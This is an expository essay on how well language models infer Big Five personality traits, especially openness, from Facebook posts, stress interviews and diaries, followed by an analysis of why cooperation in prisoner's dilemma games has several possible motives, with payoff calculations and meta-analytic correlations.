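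Behaviour is evidence of a trait if people high in that trait are more likely to show it. A post about how a film was edited is relevant to openness, but thanking friends for birthday wishes is poor evidence of agreeableness because almost everyone does it. A diary lets the writer choose the subject, so a curious person can write about ideas, and an agreeable one may describe an annoying colleague with sympathy. An interviewer who asks about a frightening event will hear about fear and coping, and perhaps about whom the speaker blames or excuses, but the speaker has little reason to be imaginative. In a negotiation over a car, the two sides want different things, so there are many chances to show agreeableness. Openness might show in an unusual offer, such as a lower price in exchange for help with moving house, but most car sales don't call for one.

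Relevant behaviour also has to appear in the material the judge sees. People select what they post, so a keen painter may never mention painting, and a kind person's favours may stay in private messages. A diary contains private thoughts, which helps a judge assess openness, but diarists seldom record their tone towards other people. An interview transcript keeps the speaker's ideas but loses the warmth or impatience in the voice. A negotiation record contains every offer but not the lowest price the seller would have accepted, so a judge can't tell how generous a concession was.

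The judge must then notice the behaviour. One remark about a poem is easy to miss among two hundred posts or in a long diary, and a sarcastic compliment in a negotiation can pass for a sincere one. Researchers can also remove evidence before the judge sees the text. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted punctuation and common English words from interview transcripts. The standard list in the software they used includes "I", "was", "not", "with" and "him", so "I was not angry with him" becomes "angry".

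Finally, the judge has to draw the right conclusion. One participant in the same study described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and friends. The model scored this person's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but the participant's own answers gave 2.0. A diary entry or post about a gallery visit can also mislead about openness if the writer's partner chose the outing. A concession in a negotiation may come from kindness or from a wish to close the deal. A careful judge also recognises when there is too little evidence to use. Piastra and Catellani (2025) found in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* that ChatGPT 4 had limited ability to recognise whether a text was representative enough to support a score.

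More text mainly helps by making more evidence of a trait available, and only up to a point. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the first 100 words of each interview, the first 1,000 words, or the whole transcript, which averaged about 3,000 words. With 100 words, most correlations with the questionnaire were below 0.06. With 1,000 words, they reached their highest values, 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness. Using the whole transcript didn't improve them further.

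### Visible traits and valued traits

Simine Vazire's 2010 self–other knowledge asymmetry model adds two properties of the trait itself: how visible it is to other people, and how value-laden it is, meaning how much people care about being high or low on it. People should know their own hidden traits best, but they may judge themselves badly on traits they prize, such as intelligence and creativity. A friend may judge those more accurately.

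Vazire compared 165 people's behaviour in laboratory tests with personality ratings by themselves, their friends and strangers. Self-ratings matched behaviour best for traits related to neuroticism, and friends' ratings matched it best for traits related to intellect. All three did about equally well for traits related to extraversion, which are easy to see.

Openness is hard to identify because much of it happens in a person's head and because most people would like to be imaginative. In the interview study, about 400 of the 518 participants rated themselves high on having an active imagination, while GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek each predicted fewer than 100 such ratings. If some of those people overrated themselves, the comparison counts correct low scores as errors. But the models may also have missed real imagination, since the interviewers asked about stressful experiences. Deciding between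 these explanations requires evidence beyond the questionnaire and transcript, such as a friend's rating or a test of creativity.

Agreeableness is value-laden too, though it is easier for others to see than imagination, at least for the people directly affected by it. A trait that is easy to see in daily life may still be hard to see in text. Anyone at a party can see who talks most, but if an interviewer gives every speaker three minutes per question, much of the difference in how much they talk disappears.

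### Openness in Facebook posts

Openness is one of the easier traits to identify from Facebook posts. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, collected two years of posts from 1,214 Italian users, most of them women and most aged 18 to 25. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which Google and OpenAI have since replaced with stronger models, scored each user without training examples. Each model scored each year of posts ten times, and the researchers averaged the scores and compared them with the users' answers to a questionnaire with two items per trait.

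With both models and both years combined, the correlation was 0.23 for extraversion, 0.20 for openness, 0.17 for conscientiousness, 0.14 for agreeableness and 0.13 for neuroticism. These correlations are weak. The two sets of openness scores, for example, share only 4% of their variation.

The study's abstract gives a higher figure for openness, 0.31, and puts it in first place. That figure estimates what the correlation would be if the questionnaire had no measurement error. The estimate divides the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which for openness was 0.42:

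$$\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.42}} \approx 0.31$$

The correction is reasonable in principle, but the 0.42 measures how closely answers to the two items agree, and a short questionnaire may include two rather different items in order to cover a broad trait. In that case, its scores are steadier than 0.42 implies and the correction is too large. It is safer to compare traits by their raw correlations, and on that basis extraversion is slightly ahead.

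An earlier study with older models found much the same ranking. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 posts from each of 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.33 for openness, 0.32 for extraversion and agreeableness, 0.29 for neuroticism and 0.26 for conscientiousness. The differences between traits were not statistically significant, so the results don't establish that openness is the easiest trait to infer, but they also don't suggest that it is especially hard. Accuracy for openness kept rising as the model saw more posts, though 20 posts were enough to reach much of the final accuracy.

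Facebook friends had also rated 68 of these users. Across the five traits, the friends' ratings correlated 0.30 on average with the users' own, about the same as GPT-4 achieved from posts alone. Peters and Matz suggest that the models are on a par with human observers. But with only 68 people, the true correlation for friends could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.50, and the friends answered a much shorter questionnaire.

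Marengo and colleagues attribute their ranking to visibility, since outsiders can observe extraversion and openness. Facebook may make openness more visible than usual, because users choose their own subjects and often share music, articles and pictures that show their tastes without anyone asking about them.

### Openness in interviews about stress

Interviews about stressful experiences gave a very different result. The 518 participants came from five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress. They spoke for up to three minutes on each of three to five prompts, starting with what they had done the day before. A firefighter, for example, then talked about the job, coping with it, a frightening event and a positive one. Participants also filled in the BFI-10, a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory.

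Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested four language models without training examples, and no trait score correlated with the questionnaire above 0.25. The same group then compared several methods on the same interviews in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 mini still did badly without training examples, even though the transcripts included the interviewers' questions. The group also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice with the same settings, training it further on interviews paired with the speakers' questionnaire scores. The table shows the correlations from both runs beside those from Facebook.

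| Trait | Facebook, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o | Facebook, GPT-4 | Interviews, GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | Interviews, GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.09, −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| Extraversion | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.09 | 0.39, 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.42, 0.40 |

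Fine-tuning apparently greatly improved the results for conscientiousness and agreeableness but not for openness. Other methods did slightly better on openness. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, reached a correlation of about 0.25 in all three of its settings, and LLaMA-2-7B reached 0.22 in its best one. The test group contained only about 104 people, so a correlation of 0.25 could reflect a true value from about 0.06 to 0.42. These interviews may contain a weak trace of openness that most of the methods missed.

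The questionnaire is part of the explanation. The BFI-10 measures openness with one item about having few artistic interests and one about having an active imagination, and neither covers intellectual curiosity. A firefighter who reads history every evening but never draws could get a low score. The two items also agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.43. Even a perfect measure of the trait would therefore correlate with the questionnaire at only about 0.65, by the same reasoning as in the Facebook correction. That limits how well any method could do, but it doesn't explain correlations near zero.

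The interview questions probably matter more. In the 2025 study, every model's predictions for the item on artistic interests had a slight negative correlation with the participants' answers. Someone describing yesterday's routine and a bad day at work has little reason to mention art, so the models had to rely on other features of the speech.

The participants also differed less in openness than in the other traits. Its standard deviation was 0.63 on the five-point scale, compared with 1.09 to 1.30 for the others. Smaller differences make it harder to rank people correctly. They also make the size of a scorer's errors misleading, because a scorer can keep its errors small by rating everyone near the average.

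### Why a small error can mean nothing

Judged by absolute error alone, openness looks like the best-predicted trait in the interviews. In the 2025 study, GPT-4.1 mini missed the questionnaire score for openness by 0.54 points on average, while errors on the other traits were generally above 1. But by the earlier rule of 0.8 standard deviations for roughly normal scores, always guessing the group's average gives a slightly smaller error:

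$$0.80 \times 0.63 \approx 0.50$$

The model read about 3,000 words from each person and did no better than someone who had read none.

A second error measure, the root mean squared error (RMSE), leads to the same conclusion without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. It is the square root of the average squared error. For someone who always guesses the average, the RMSE equals the standard deviation by definition.

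| Trait | RMSE from always guessing the average | RMSE of GPT-4.1 mini, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Neuroticism | 1.23 | 1.46 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.30 | 1.59 |
| Agreeableness | 1.13 | 1.63 |

The model does worse than the constant guess on all four traits. The comparison puts a zero-shot scorer at a slight disadvantage because it isn't given the group's average, but a personality assessment should at least beat a constant guess. Openness has the smallest error in both columns only because people's openness scores were close together.

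The choice of baseline can hide this problem. Marengo and colleagues compared their models with random guesses spread evenly over the seven-point scale, and for openness the models' squared error was 72% lower. Random guessing is easy to beat because the randomness adds error. Answering 4 for every user would have lowered the squared error by 56% if the random guesses could be fractions, and by 74% if they were whole numbers. The 72% is therefore little evidence that the models could tell one user's openness from another's. The correlation of 0.20 is better evidence, because giving everyone the same score can't produce a correlation.

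### Whether the fine-tuned model learned traits or groups

The high correlations for conscientiousness and agreeableness have a different weakness. The five pooled studies interviewed firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, adults who had been through an injury or traumatic event, first-year college students and adults from the community. The prompts differed between studies, so a sentence or two is usually enough to tell which group a speaker belongs to. If the groups also differed in average conscientiousness, a model could learn to give each speaker their group's average. Its scores would correlate with the questionnaire scores even if it could not distinguish more conscientious firefighters from less conscientious ones.

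This shortcut alone would produce a correlation equal to the square root of the share of variation in conscientiousness that lies between groups. To reach 0.718, that share would have to be 52%. Two groups of equal size would then need averages about 1.9 points apart on a five-point scale. A gap that large between, say, firefighters and students would be extraordinary, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain the whole result. It could still explain a large part. If a quarter of the variation lay between groups, group averages alone would give a correlation of 0.50.

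The spread of the scores is a reason to take this seriously. A BFI-10 trait score is the average of two answers from 1 to 5, so it can take nine values. If all nine were equally common, the standard deviation would be 1.29. The reported standard deviation for conscientiousness is 1.30, which is very large for a personality questionnaire, where answers usually cluster. In Soto and John's student sample, the standard deviation for agreeableness was 0.62, though on a longer questionnaire. Pooling groups with very different averages would produce such a wide spread, whether the people really differed or the original studies recorded their answers differently.

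Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which converts each transcript into a list of numbers and fits a regression to them. Its correlation for conscientiousness fell from 0.58 after training on 82 people to 0.48 after training on all 414. This is only a hint that the model learned the five group averages, which takes few examples, rather than subtle habits of speech, which would normally take more. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a fixed setting in the regression may be partly responsible for the drop.

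There is also evidence that fine-tuning helps. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* examined a large sample of written answers to open-ended personality assessments. The models' agreement with self-reports increased as researchers customised them more, and was lowest for zero-shot models. Some of the improvement in the interviews may likewise come from models learning how people's speech relates to their questionnaire answers.

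A researcher could test this by training the model on four of the groups and scoring the fifth, by calculating the correlation separately within each group, or by comparing the model with a baseline that uses only each person's group. Zhu and colleagues used a single split of the pooled sample, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. If the split mixed the groups, as a random one would, the model could learn group averages in training and use them to predict scores in the test set. They do warn that the findings may not apply equally to each population.

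The Facebook studies controlled better for such shortcuts. Marengo and colleagues removed the influence of age and sex from their correlations, so inferring that a user was a young woman would not have improved their models' results. Peters and Matz adjusted GPT's scores for gender and for age in separate checks, and the correlations did not change significantly.

Models can also learn to recognise individual authors. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 935,000 posts by at most 1,568 Reddit users and treated each post as an independent sample. With roughly 600 posts per person, a random split would put nearly every author in both the training and the test data. A model could then recognise an author's favourite subjects and repeat the score it had learned for that author.

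If the five groups had similar average openness, the shortcut would have helped with conscientiousness but not with openness. The gap between 0.72 and −0.14 may therefore reflect the make-up of the sample as well as what people's speech reveals.

### Essays, diaries and streams of thought

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, tested GPT-4 and four small open models on 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays, the Facebook histories of about 250 people and 14,221 Reddit posts. The models received no examples and had to answer yes or no for each trait. Openness and agreeableness were easier to identify, and extraversion and neuroticism were the hardest.

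The successes were modest, however. Di Cursi and colleagues looked for experiments in which the model had an F1 score of at least 0.5 both for people with a trait and for people without it. The F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the people in a group and is usually right when it assigns someone to that group. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 if the groups were equally large. Only 13 of the 135 experiments reached 0.5 for both groups, mostly for agreeableness and openness in the essays and Facebook histories. Just one gave consistently balanced results, with F1 scores of about 0.6 for agreeableness on Facebook.

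These results agree with those of Marengo and colleagues on openness but contradict them on extraversion, although both studies used Facebook posts. The yes-or-no format may partly explain the disagreement, since it ignores differences among people on the same side of the dividing line. The prompts may also contribute, because Di Cursi and colleagues told the open models to judge the text and not the person. They note that earlier researchers also found some traits easier to identify than others, but which traits were easier varied with the dataset and the method.

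Zero-shot scoring can work well on material that people produce freely. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial models score spontaneous streams of thought from one sample and daily video diaries from another. The models answered personality questions as they judged each person would, according to *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan news article about the study. Agreement with self-reports matched or exceeded established benchmarks, including how well people's self-ratings agree with ratings by others, and was strongest when the scores of all the models were averaged. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

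Wright and colleagues' main result covers the Big Five together, so it is better evidence about free narrative as a source than about openness in particular. It does suggest that a lack of training examples can't be the only reason the models failed on the stress interviews. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the unconstrained form of the diaries and thought streams partly explains the difference in results. The Realistic Accuracy Model supports this view, since people who choose their own subjects have more chances to produce behaviour relevant to traits that an interviewer never asks about.

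### Accuracy belongs to a trait and a source together

Language models can rank people's openness from Facebook posts a little better than chance, but most methods failed to do so from interviews about stress. These results don't show that openness is hard to infer from text in general. The results for agreeableness also vary between sources. It came fourth of the five traits on Facebook in the study by Marengo and colleagues, and second in the interviews after fine-tuning.

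Results for a trait may depend on the questionnaire as well as the source of the text. In the stress interviews, openness was measured with two items about art and imagination, whereas the Italian Facebook users rated how open to new experiences and how conventional they were. A person who travels constantly but has no interest in art would get different openness scores from the two questionnaires. The studies also differed in language, age group and scoring method, so the source may not explain the whole difference between the Facebook and interview results.

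To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would need to collect posts, diaries, interviews and negotiations from the same people, give everyone the same long questionnaire, and have the same model score each source separately. If openness showed in the posts but not in the negotiations, they could attribute the difference to the source. They could also check each facet of openness separately, since a source that reveals intellectual curiosity may reveal nothing about an interest in art.

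## Why cooperation in a game has more than one explanation

Every player in a game faces the same choices and payoffs, so a researcher can work out what each explanation of a move predicts. Zhang and colleagues used the following payoffs in their test of language models:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 for the player, 2 for the partner | 0 for the player, 3 for the partner |
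| **Player defects** | 3 for the player, 0 for the partner | 0 for both |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns the player 3 points instead of 2. If the partner defects, the player gets nothing either way. So in a single round, defecting never earns fewer points than cooperating. Someone who cares only about her own points can't gain by cooperating, however much she likes or dislikes risk. Attitudes to risk matter only when each option is better in some circumstances and worse in others.

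### Motives in a single round

People do cooperate in single rounds, and concern for the partner is only one possible reason. Thielmann and colleagues distinguish six social motives, which are ways of weighing one's own outcome against another person's. Applied to these payoffs, they predict the following choices:

| Motive | What the player wants | If she expects cooperation | If she expects defection |
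|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | The highest payoff for the partner | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Social welfare | The highest total | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Fairness | The smallest difference between the two | Cooperate | Defect |
| Individualism | The highest payoff for herself | Defect | Either |
| Competitiveness | The largest lead over the partner | Defect | Defect |
| Spite | The lowest payoff for the partner | Defect | Defect |

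A player who expects cooperation and returns it may be altruistic, or she may just dislike unequal results or wasted points. Thielmann and colleagues note that telling these motives apart often requires comparing a person's choices across several games.

A mildly kind player can behave oddly, cooperating only with partners who defect. Suppose she values each of her partner's points a quarter as much as one of her own. If her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 to her and defecting is worth 3, so she defects. If her partner defects, cooperating is worth 0.75 and defecting is worth 0, so she cooperates, because this gives her partner points without reducing her own.

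### How caution can produce cooperation over six rounds

A player who cares only about her own points may have a reason to cooperate when the game lasts several rounds. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her partner will defect for the rest of the game once she defects, and a 70% chance that her partner will cooperate whatever she does. After she has defected, cooperating again gains her nothing with either kind of partner, so she only has to decide when to defect first.

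The last column below describes a cautious player who values a total at its square root, so 16 points are worth only twice as much to her as 4.

| First defection | Total if the partner retaliates | Total if the partner does not | Average total | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 3.489 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 17 | 13.4 | 3.557 |
| Round 3 | 7 | 16 | 13.3 | 3.594 |
| Round 4 | 9 | 15 | 13.2 | 3.611 |
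| Round 5 | 11 | 14 | 13.1 | 3.614 |
| Round 6 | 13 | 13 | 13.0 | 3.606 |
| Never | 12 | 12 | 12.0 | 3.464 |

A risk-neutral player, who cares only about the average, defects at once. She earns a guaranteed 2 points for each round she waits, but in each round after defecting she has a 70% chance of earning 3 points, or 2.1 on average. The cautious player cooperates four times and defects in round 5. She gives up 0.4 points on average, but raises her worst possible total from 3 to 11. An even more cautious player would wait until round 6. No amount of caution would make her cooperate in round 6, because her partner can no longer retaliate.

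Beliefs can have the same effect as caution. If the risk-neutral player thinks the chance of retaliation is 35% instead of 30%, she expects each round after a defection to earn her 1.95 points on average, which is less than the 2 points from waiting. She now also cooperates for five rounds, since this earns her 13 points while defecting at once earns 12.75 on average. An assessor who sees several cooperative moves followed by a late defection can't tell whether the player is cautious or just thinks retaliation is slightly more likely, and neither explanation requires kindness.

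### When caution favours defection

Caution can also discourage cooperation. Suppose mutual defection gives each player 1 point instead of 0, so being exploited is worse than defecting together. The player thinks there is a 20% chance that her partner will cooperate until she defects, and an 80% chance that the partner will always defect. She can defect throughout, or she can test the partner by cooperating in the first round. If the partner also cooperates, she keeps cooperating through round 5 and defects in round 6. If the partner defects, she defects from then on.

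| Payoff for mutual defection | Plan | Total with a cooperative partner | Total with a defecting partner | Average total | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test the partner | 13 | 5 | 6.6 | 2.510 |
| 1 | Defect throughout | 8 | 6 | 6.4 | 2.525 |
| 0 | Test the partner | 13 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.721 |
| 0 | Defect throughout | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.346 |

When mutual defection earns each player 1 point, a player who tests the partner by cooperating risks losing a point. A risk-neutral player takes that risk, while a cautious player defects. When mutual defection earns nothing, a player loses nothing if the test fails, so both kinds of player cooperate in the first round. Caution can therefore be positively related, negatively related or unrelated to cooperation, depending on the payoffs and on whether the player mainly fears retaliation or exploitation.

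The psychologists Andreas Glöckner and Benjamin Hilbig similarly reported in 2012 that risk aversion leads to cooperation in environments friendly to cooperation, although people usually think of cooperating as the risky choice.

### What a game allows a trait to show

The calculations show what could produce cooperation. To find out which traits are linked to it among real players, Thielmann and colleagues combined 3,523 results on 51 traits. They identify four broad affordances in games of this kind:

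| Affordance | When it is present | What it lets a player show |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | A player can gain at another's expense, especially without fear of retaliation | Concern for others however they behave |
| Reciprocity | A player can respond to what the other has done | Concern for others that depends on how they behave |
| Temporal conflict | An immediate gain conflicts with a longer-term interest | Self-control |
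| Dependence under uncertainty | The result depends on another person's unknown choice | Beliefs about whether others will cooperate |

A dictator can exploit the recipient, who cannot reward or punish the dictator, so the dictator game is a fairly direct test of unconditional concern. A prisoner's dilemma repeated with the same partner has all four affordances. Cooperation there may come from concern, a habit of returning favours, self-control or optimism about the partner.

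The framework predicts reasonably well which traits correlate with prosocial behaviour, meaning choices that benefit the other player, such as giving, cooperating or returning money. Of the 33 traits that Thielmann and colleagues linked to at least one affordance, 30 had a correlation with prosocial behaviour of at least .05 in either direction, compared with only 5 of the 18 unlinked traits.

A later test by Popov and Thielmann (2024), *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, was less favourable. They gave 2,479 people questionnaires on 21 traits and had them play six games for money, then used a statistical model to extract what the traits linked to each affordance have in common. Beliefs about other people predicted behaviour in both games where players depended on someone else's unknown choice, but unconditional concern predicted behaviour in only one of the two games that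 allowed exploitation. The evidence was relatively weak for reciprocity and temporal conflict, the two affordances that repetition adds to a prisoner's dilemma. A longer game with the same partner therefore may not reveal much more about a player's traits, even though it gives those traits more opportunities to affect behaviour.

### How strongly traits predict choices

Across all games, the correlations between traits and prosocial behaviour ranged from −.18 for sadism to .26 for social value orientation, which is the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. *Supplemental Materials accompanying the manuscript "Personality and Prosocial Behavior"* lists the results for each game, including the public goods game, in which members of a group pay into a common pot and the experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among them. The correlations below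 are corrected for measurement error, and a dash marks combinations with too few studies.

| Game and role | Agreeableness (Big Five) | Openness | Honesty-humility | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | .16 | .07 | .26 | .02 |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | .08 | .06 | .09 | – |
| Ultimatum game, responder | .07 | .06 | .02 | – |
| Trust game, sender | .09 | .08 | .11 | .11 |
| Trust game, receiver | .13 | .08 | .22 | .04 |
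| Prisoner's dilemma | .05 | .04 | .20 | .07 |
| Public goods game | .09 | .08 | .15 | .13 |

Agreeableness has one of its weakest correlations, .05, with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This estimate comes from 27 samples with 5,624 people, so it is unlikely to be due to a small sample. A player whose cooperation is one standard deviation above average should be only about 0.05 standard deviations above average in agreeableness. In Soto and John's student sample, that would be 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

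We can also express this result as a likelihood ratio. Suppose half of all players cooperate, and a researcher divides the players into a more agreeable half and a less agreeable half. If the correlation between cooperating and being in the more agreeable half is .05, then 52.5% of that half cooperate, compared with 47.5% of the other half. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favour of agreeableness. A correlation of .20, the figure for honesty-humility, would give a ratio of 1.5, which is more useful but still weak evidence about any one person.

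The link between honesty-humility and behaviour also varies between games, in a way that fits the trait's definition. It is strongest for dictators and for receivers in the trust game, who can keep the money without fear of retaliation. It is very weak for responders in the ultimatum game, who can't exploit anyone. The type of game accounted for 71% of the variation in honesty-humility's correlations with behaviour, compared with 32% for agreeableness. If cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma reflects any broad trait, that trait is more likely to be honesty-humility, which the Big Five does not measure separately.

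Social value orientation correlates more strongly with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, at .32. But researchers usually measure it by asking people to choose between ways of dividing points, which is much like playing a game. Thielmann and colleagues warn that this similarity probably explains part of the correlation.

The choice of questionnaire also matters. Across all games, agreeableness correlated with prosocial behaviour at .21 when researchers used the Big Five Aspect Scales, which DeYoung and colleagues designed to measure two aspects of each trait, but at .09 when they used versions of the Big Five Inventory. The correlation was similar whether games involved real money (.11) or hypothetical payments (.14).

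### How the payoffs change what a move reveals

Thielmann and colleagues also compared games by how strongly the players' interests conflict. The usual measure is the K index. It divides the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs:

$$K = \frac{\text{mutual cooperation} - \text{mutual defection}}{\text{defecting alone} - \text{cooperating alone}}$$

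A low K means strong conflict. The payoffs of 2, 3, 0 and 0 give K = 2/3, or about 0.67. The version in which each player holds 10 points and may send them to the other gives 10/30, or about 0.33. Thielmann and colleagues set the boundary between high and low conflict at 0.4, so the first version has low conflict and the second has high conflict.

Traits that involve concern for others generally correlated more strongly with cooperation when conflict was high. For honesty-humility, the correlation was .19 in high-conflict games and .15 in low-conflict games. Antisocial traits had negative correlations with cooperation, and these were stronger when conflict was low. For competitiveness, the correlation was −.05 in high-conflict games and −.17 in low-conflict games. For Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative style of dealing with people, the figures were −.10 and −.22.

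One possible explanation is diagnosticity, or how much a choice reveals about a player's motives. When conflict is low, most people have some reason to cooperate, so defection reveals more than cooperation. The reverse is true when conflict is high. If this is right, the payoffs of 2, 3, 0 and 0 are better for identifying competitive players than kind ones.

### Openness, neuroticism and risk-taking

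Openness is an exception to the framework. It has no link to any of the four affordances, yet its correlation with prosocial behaviour was .07 across 164 samples. Reuben Kline and colleagues had also found a positive relationship in a 2019 meta-analysis of 15 experiments, in which agreeableness and openness were the only Big Five traits associated with prosocial behaviour.

The cause is unclear. People who enjoy thinking may be better at seeing the long-term benefits of cooperation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation is also .07 in the dictator game, which has no later rounds to plan for. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation correlates at .04 with openness and .05 with agreeableness, so it is an almost equally poor sign of both traits.

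The payoff analysis suggests that neuroticism might have opposite effects that cancel out. Anxious people may dislike risk, and caution favours cooperation in some games and defection in others. In 2011, Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues connected neuroticism with behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma and pointed to attitudes to risk as part of the explanation. In the meta-analysis, however, the average correlation for the prisoner's dilemma was .01, and Thielmann and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in a new study would probably lie between −.07 and .09. Large effects in opposite directions would have produced a wider range, so neuroticism probably has little effect in most versions of the game.

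The range for risk-taking is wider. People who are comfortable with risk cooperated slightly more on average in the prisoner's dilemma, but the correlation of .07 was not statistically significant, and the expected range for a new study is −.10 to .24. In the public goods game, the average correlation was .13 and the range was −.16 to .41. The ranges may be this wide because the direction of the effect depends on the details of each game, although differences in how researchers measured risk-taking could also produce them.

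On average, then, cautious people cooperate a little less. This is a reason to doubt that risk aversion usually explains cooperation, but it may still do so in a particular game. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, being exploited pays less than mutual defection, so cooperating exposes a player to a loss. With payoffs of 2, 3, 0 and 0, both outcomes pay 0, so cooperating carries no such loss, and a player who fears retaliation may cooperate out of caution. A researcher using those payoffs would have to measure the players' attitudes to risk separately.

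### Strategy and intelligence in repeated games

If much of the cooperation in repeated games is strategic, agreeableness should matter less there than in single rounds, because disagreeable players also have a reason to cooperate. *Supplemental Materials* reports that, across the prisoner's dilemma and similar group games, agreeableness correlated with cooperation at .08 in single encounters and at .03 in repeated games where players learned what the others had done. The difference is in the expected direction but was not statistically significant, so it is only weak support.

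HEXACO agreeableness showed the opposite pattern, rising from .07 in single encounters to .18 in repeated games. Tolerance of exploitation is central to this version of the trait, and a player can show it only if there is a next round. The repeated-game result comes from only four samples with 466 people. Still, it suggests that a repeated game might be a better test of forgiveness than of general kindness, provided that the partner sometimes defects.

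The economists Anna Dreber, Drew Fudenberg and David Rand tested strategic cooperation more directly in 2014. They compared how much people gave in a dictator game with how they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In some versions of the repeated game, two selfish players could sustain cooperation because each would lose in the long run by defecting. People who gave more as dictators cooperated more only in the other versions, where selfish players had no reason to cooperate. The researchers concluded that the players cooperated in repeated games mainly to earn more over time.

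This result is more informative than a weak correlation with a questionnaire because it links generosity to cooperation that strategy can't explain. But it depends on treating giving in a dictator game as a measure of altruism, and a player may also give because she thinks the experimenter expects her to.

Recognising the long-term benefit of cooperation takes some thought. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos separated people into groups with higher and lower scores on intelligence, agreeableness or conscientiousness, and had the members of each group play repeated games with one another. They reported in 2019 that intelligence had a large and lasting positive effect on cooperation, especially where players had to weigh an immediate gain against a later loss. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also increased cooperation, but only temporarily.

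An assessor who reads cooperation in a repeated game as kindness may therefore be partly measuring intelligence. The two could be hard to separate in a long game between capable players, because the effect of agreeableness fades but the effect of intelligence lasts. The first few rounds may reveal more about agreeableness than the later ones, which is another reason not to rely on the overall rate of cooperation.

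### What stable behaviour does not settle

Someone who believes that games reveal personality can reply that people behave consistently in them, with correlations of .70 to .80 within the same game and about .40 between games. Something lasting about the players must produce this consistency.

That is a good argument that choices in games are not mostly noise. It also makes it harder to attribute the weak correlations with agreeableness to noise. If noise were hiding a strong relationship, correcting for it would reveal one, but with a reliability of .70, the correction raises a correlation of .05 only to .06.

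Combining several games helps a little more. The correlations for agreeableness in the table above average about .10. If $r$ is the correlation between the trait and behaviour in each game, and $c$ is the correlation between behaviour in any two games, the average of $k$ games correlates with the trait at

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,c}}$$

With $r = .10$ and $c = .40$, averaging six games gives a correlation of .14, and averaging an unlimited number would give only .16. The correlation stays low because averaging strengthens everything the games have in common, and most of that is evidently not agreeableness as questionnaires measure it.

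Several lasting characteristics could explain the rest. A person may generally expect others to cooperate, be good at planning ahead, dislike risk or habitually follow a rule such as copying the partner's last move. Trust in other people, for example, correlates at .12 with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, more than twice the figure for agreeableness. Expectations don't fully explain this correlation, because trusting people also give more in the dictator game, where the outcome doesn't depend on anyone else's choice.

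A strategic player would consistently cooperate in repeated games and consistently keep the money in dictator games. A player who is kind only to people who can return the kindness would do the same. In both cases, behaviour would be highly stable within each game but less strongly related between the two games.

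## Experiments that separate the motives behind the same act

A calculating player and a player who is kind only to people who can return it may both cooperate with a repeated partner and keep all the money in a dictator game. A known final round with a partner who has always cooperated might tell them apart, because the calculating player would defect and the other would repay the partner's cooperation.

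Economists and psychologists have designed many experiments that start with an act two motives explain equally well, then change one feature of the situation so that each motive would lead to a different act.

| Act | Change to the situation | What one motive predicts | What the other predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering half the money | The recipient can't refuse | Fairness: the same offer | Fear of rejection: a lower offer |
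| Sending money to a stranger | The stranger can't return any | Generosity: the same amount | Trust: nothing |
| Sending money to a stranger | A computer decides what comes back | Taste for risk: it guides both choices | Trust: risk matters only with the computer |
| Paying into a common pot | Paying in no longer helps anyone | Kindness: nothing | Confusion: the same amount |
| Returning part of a sum | The sum changes without the sender's knowledge | Guilt: the same amount | Dislike of inequality: the same share |
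| Dividing money equally | The player can avoid knowing whom she harms | Concern: she finds out | Wanting to appear fair: she may not |
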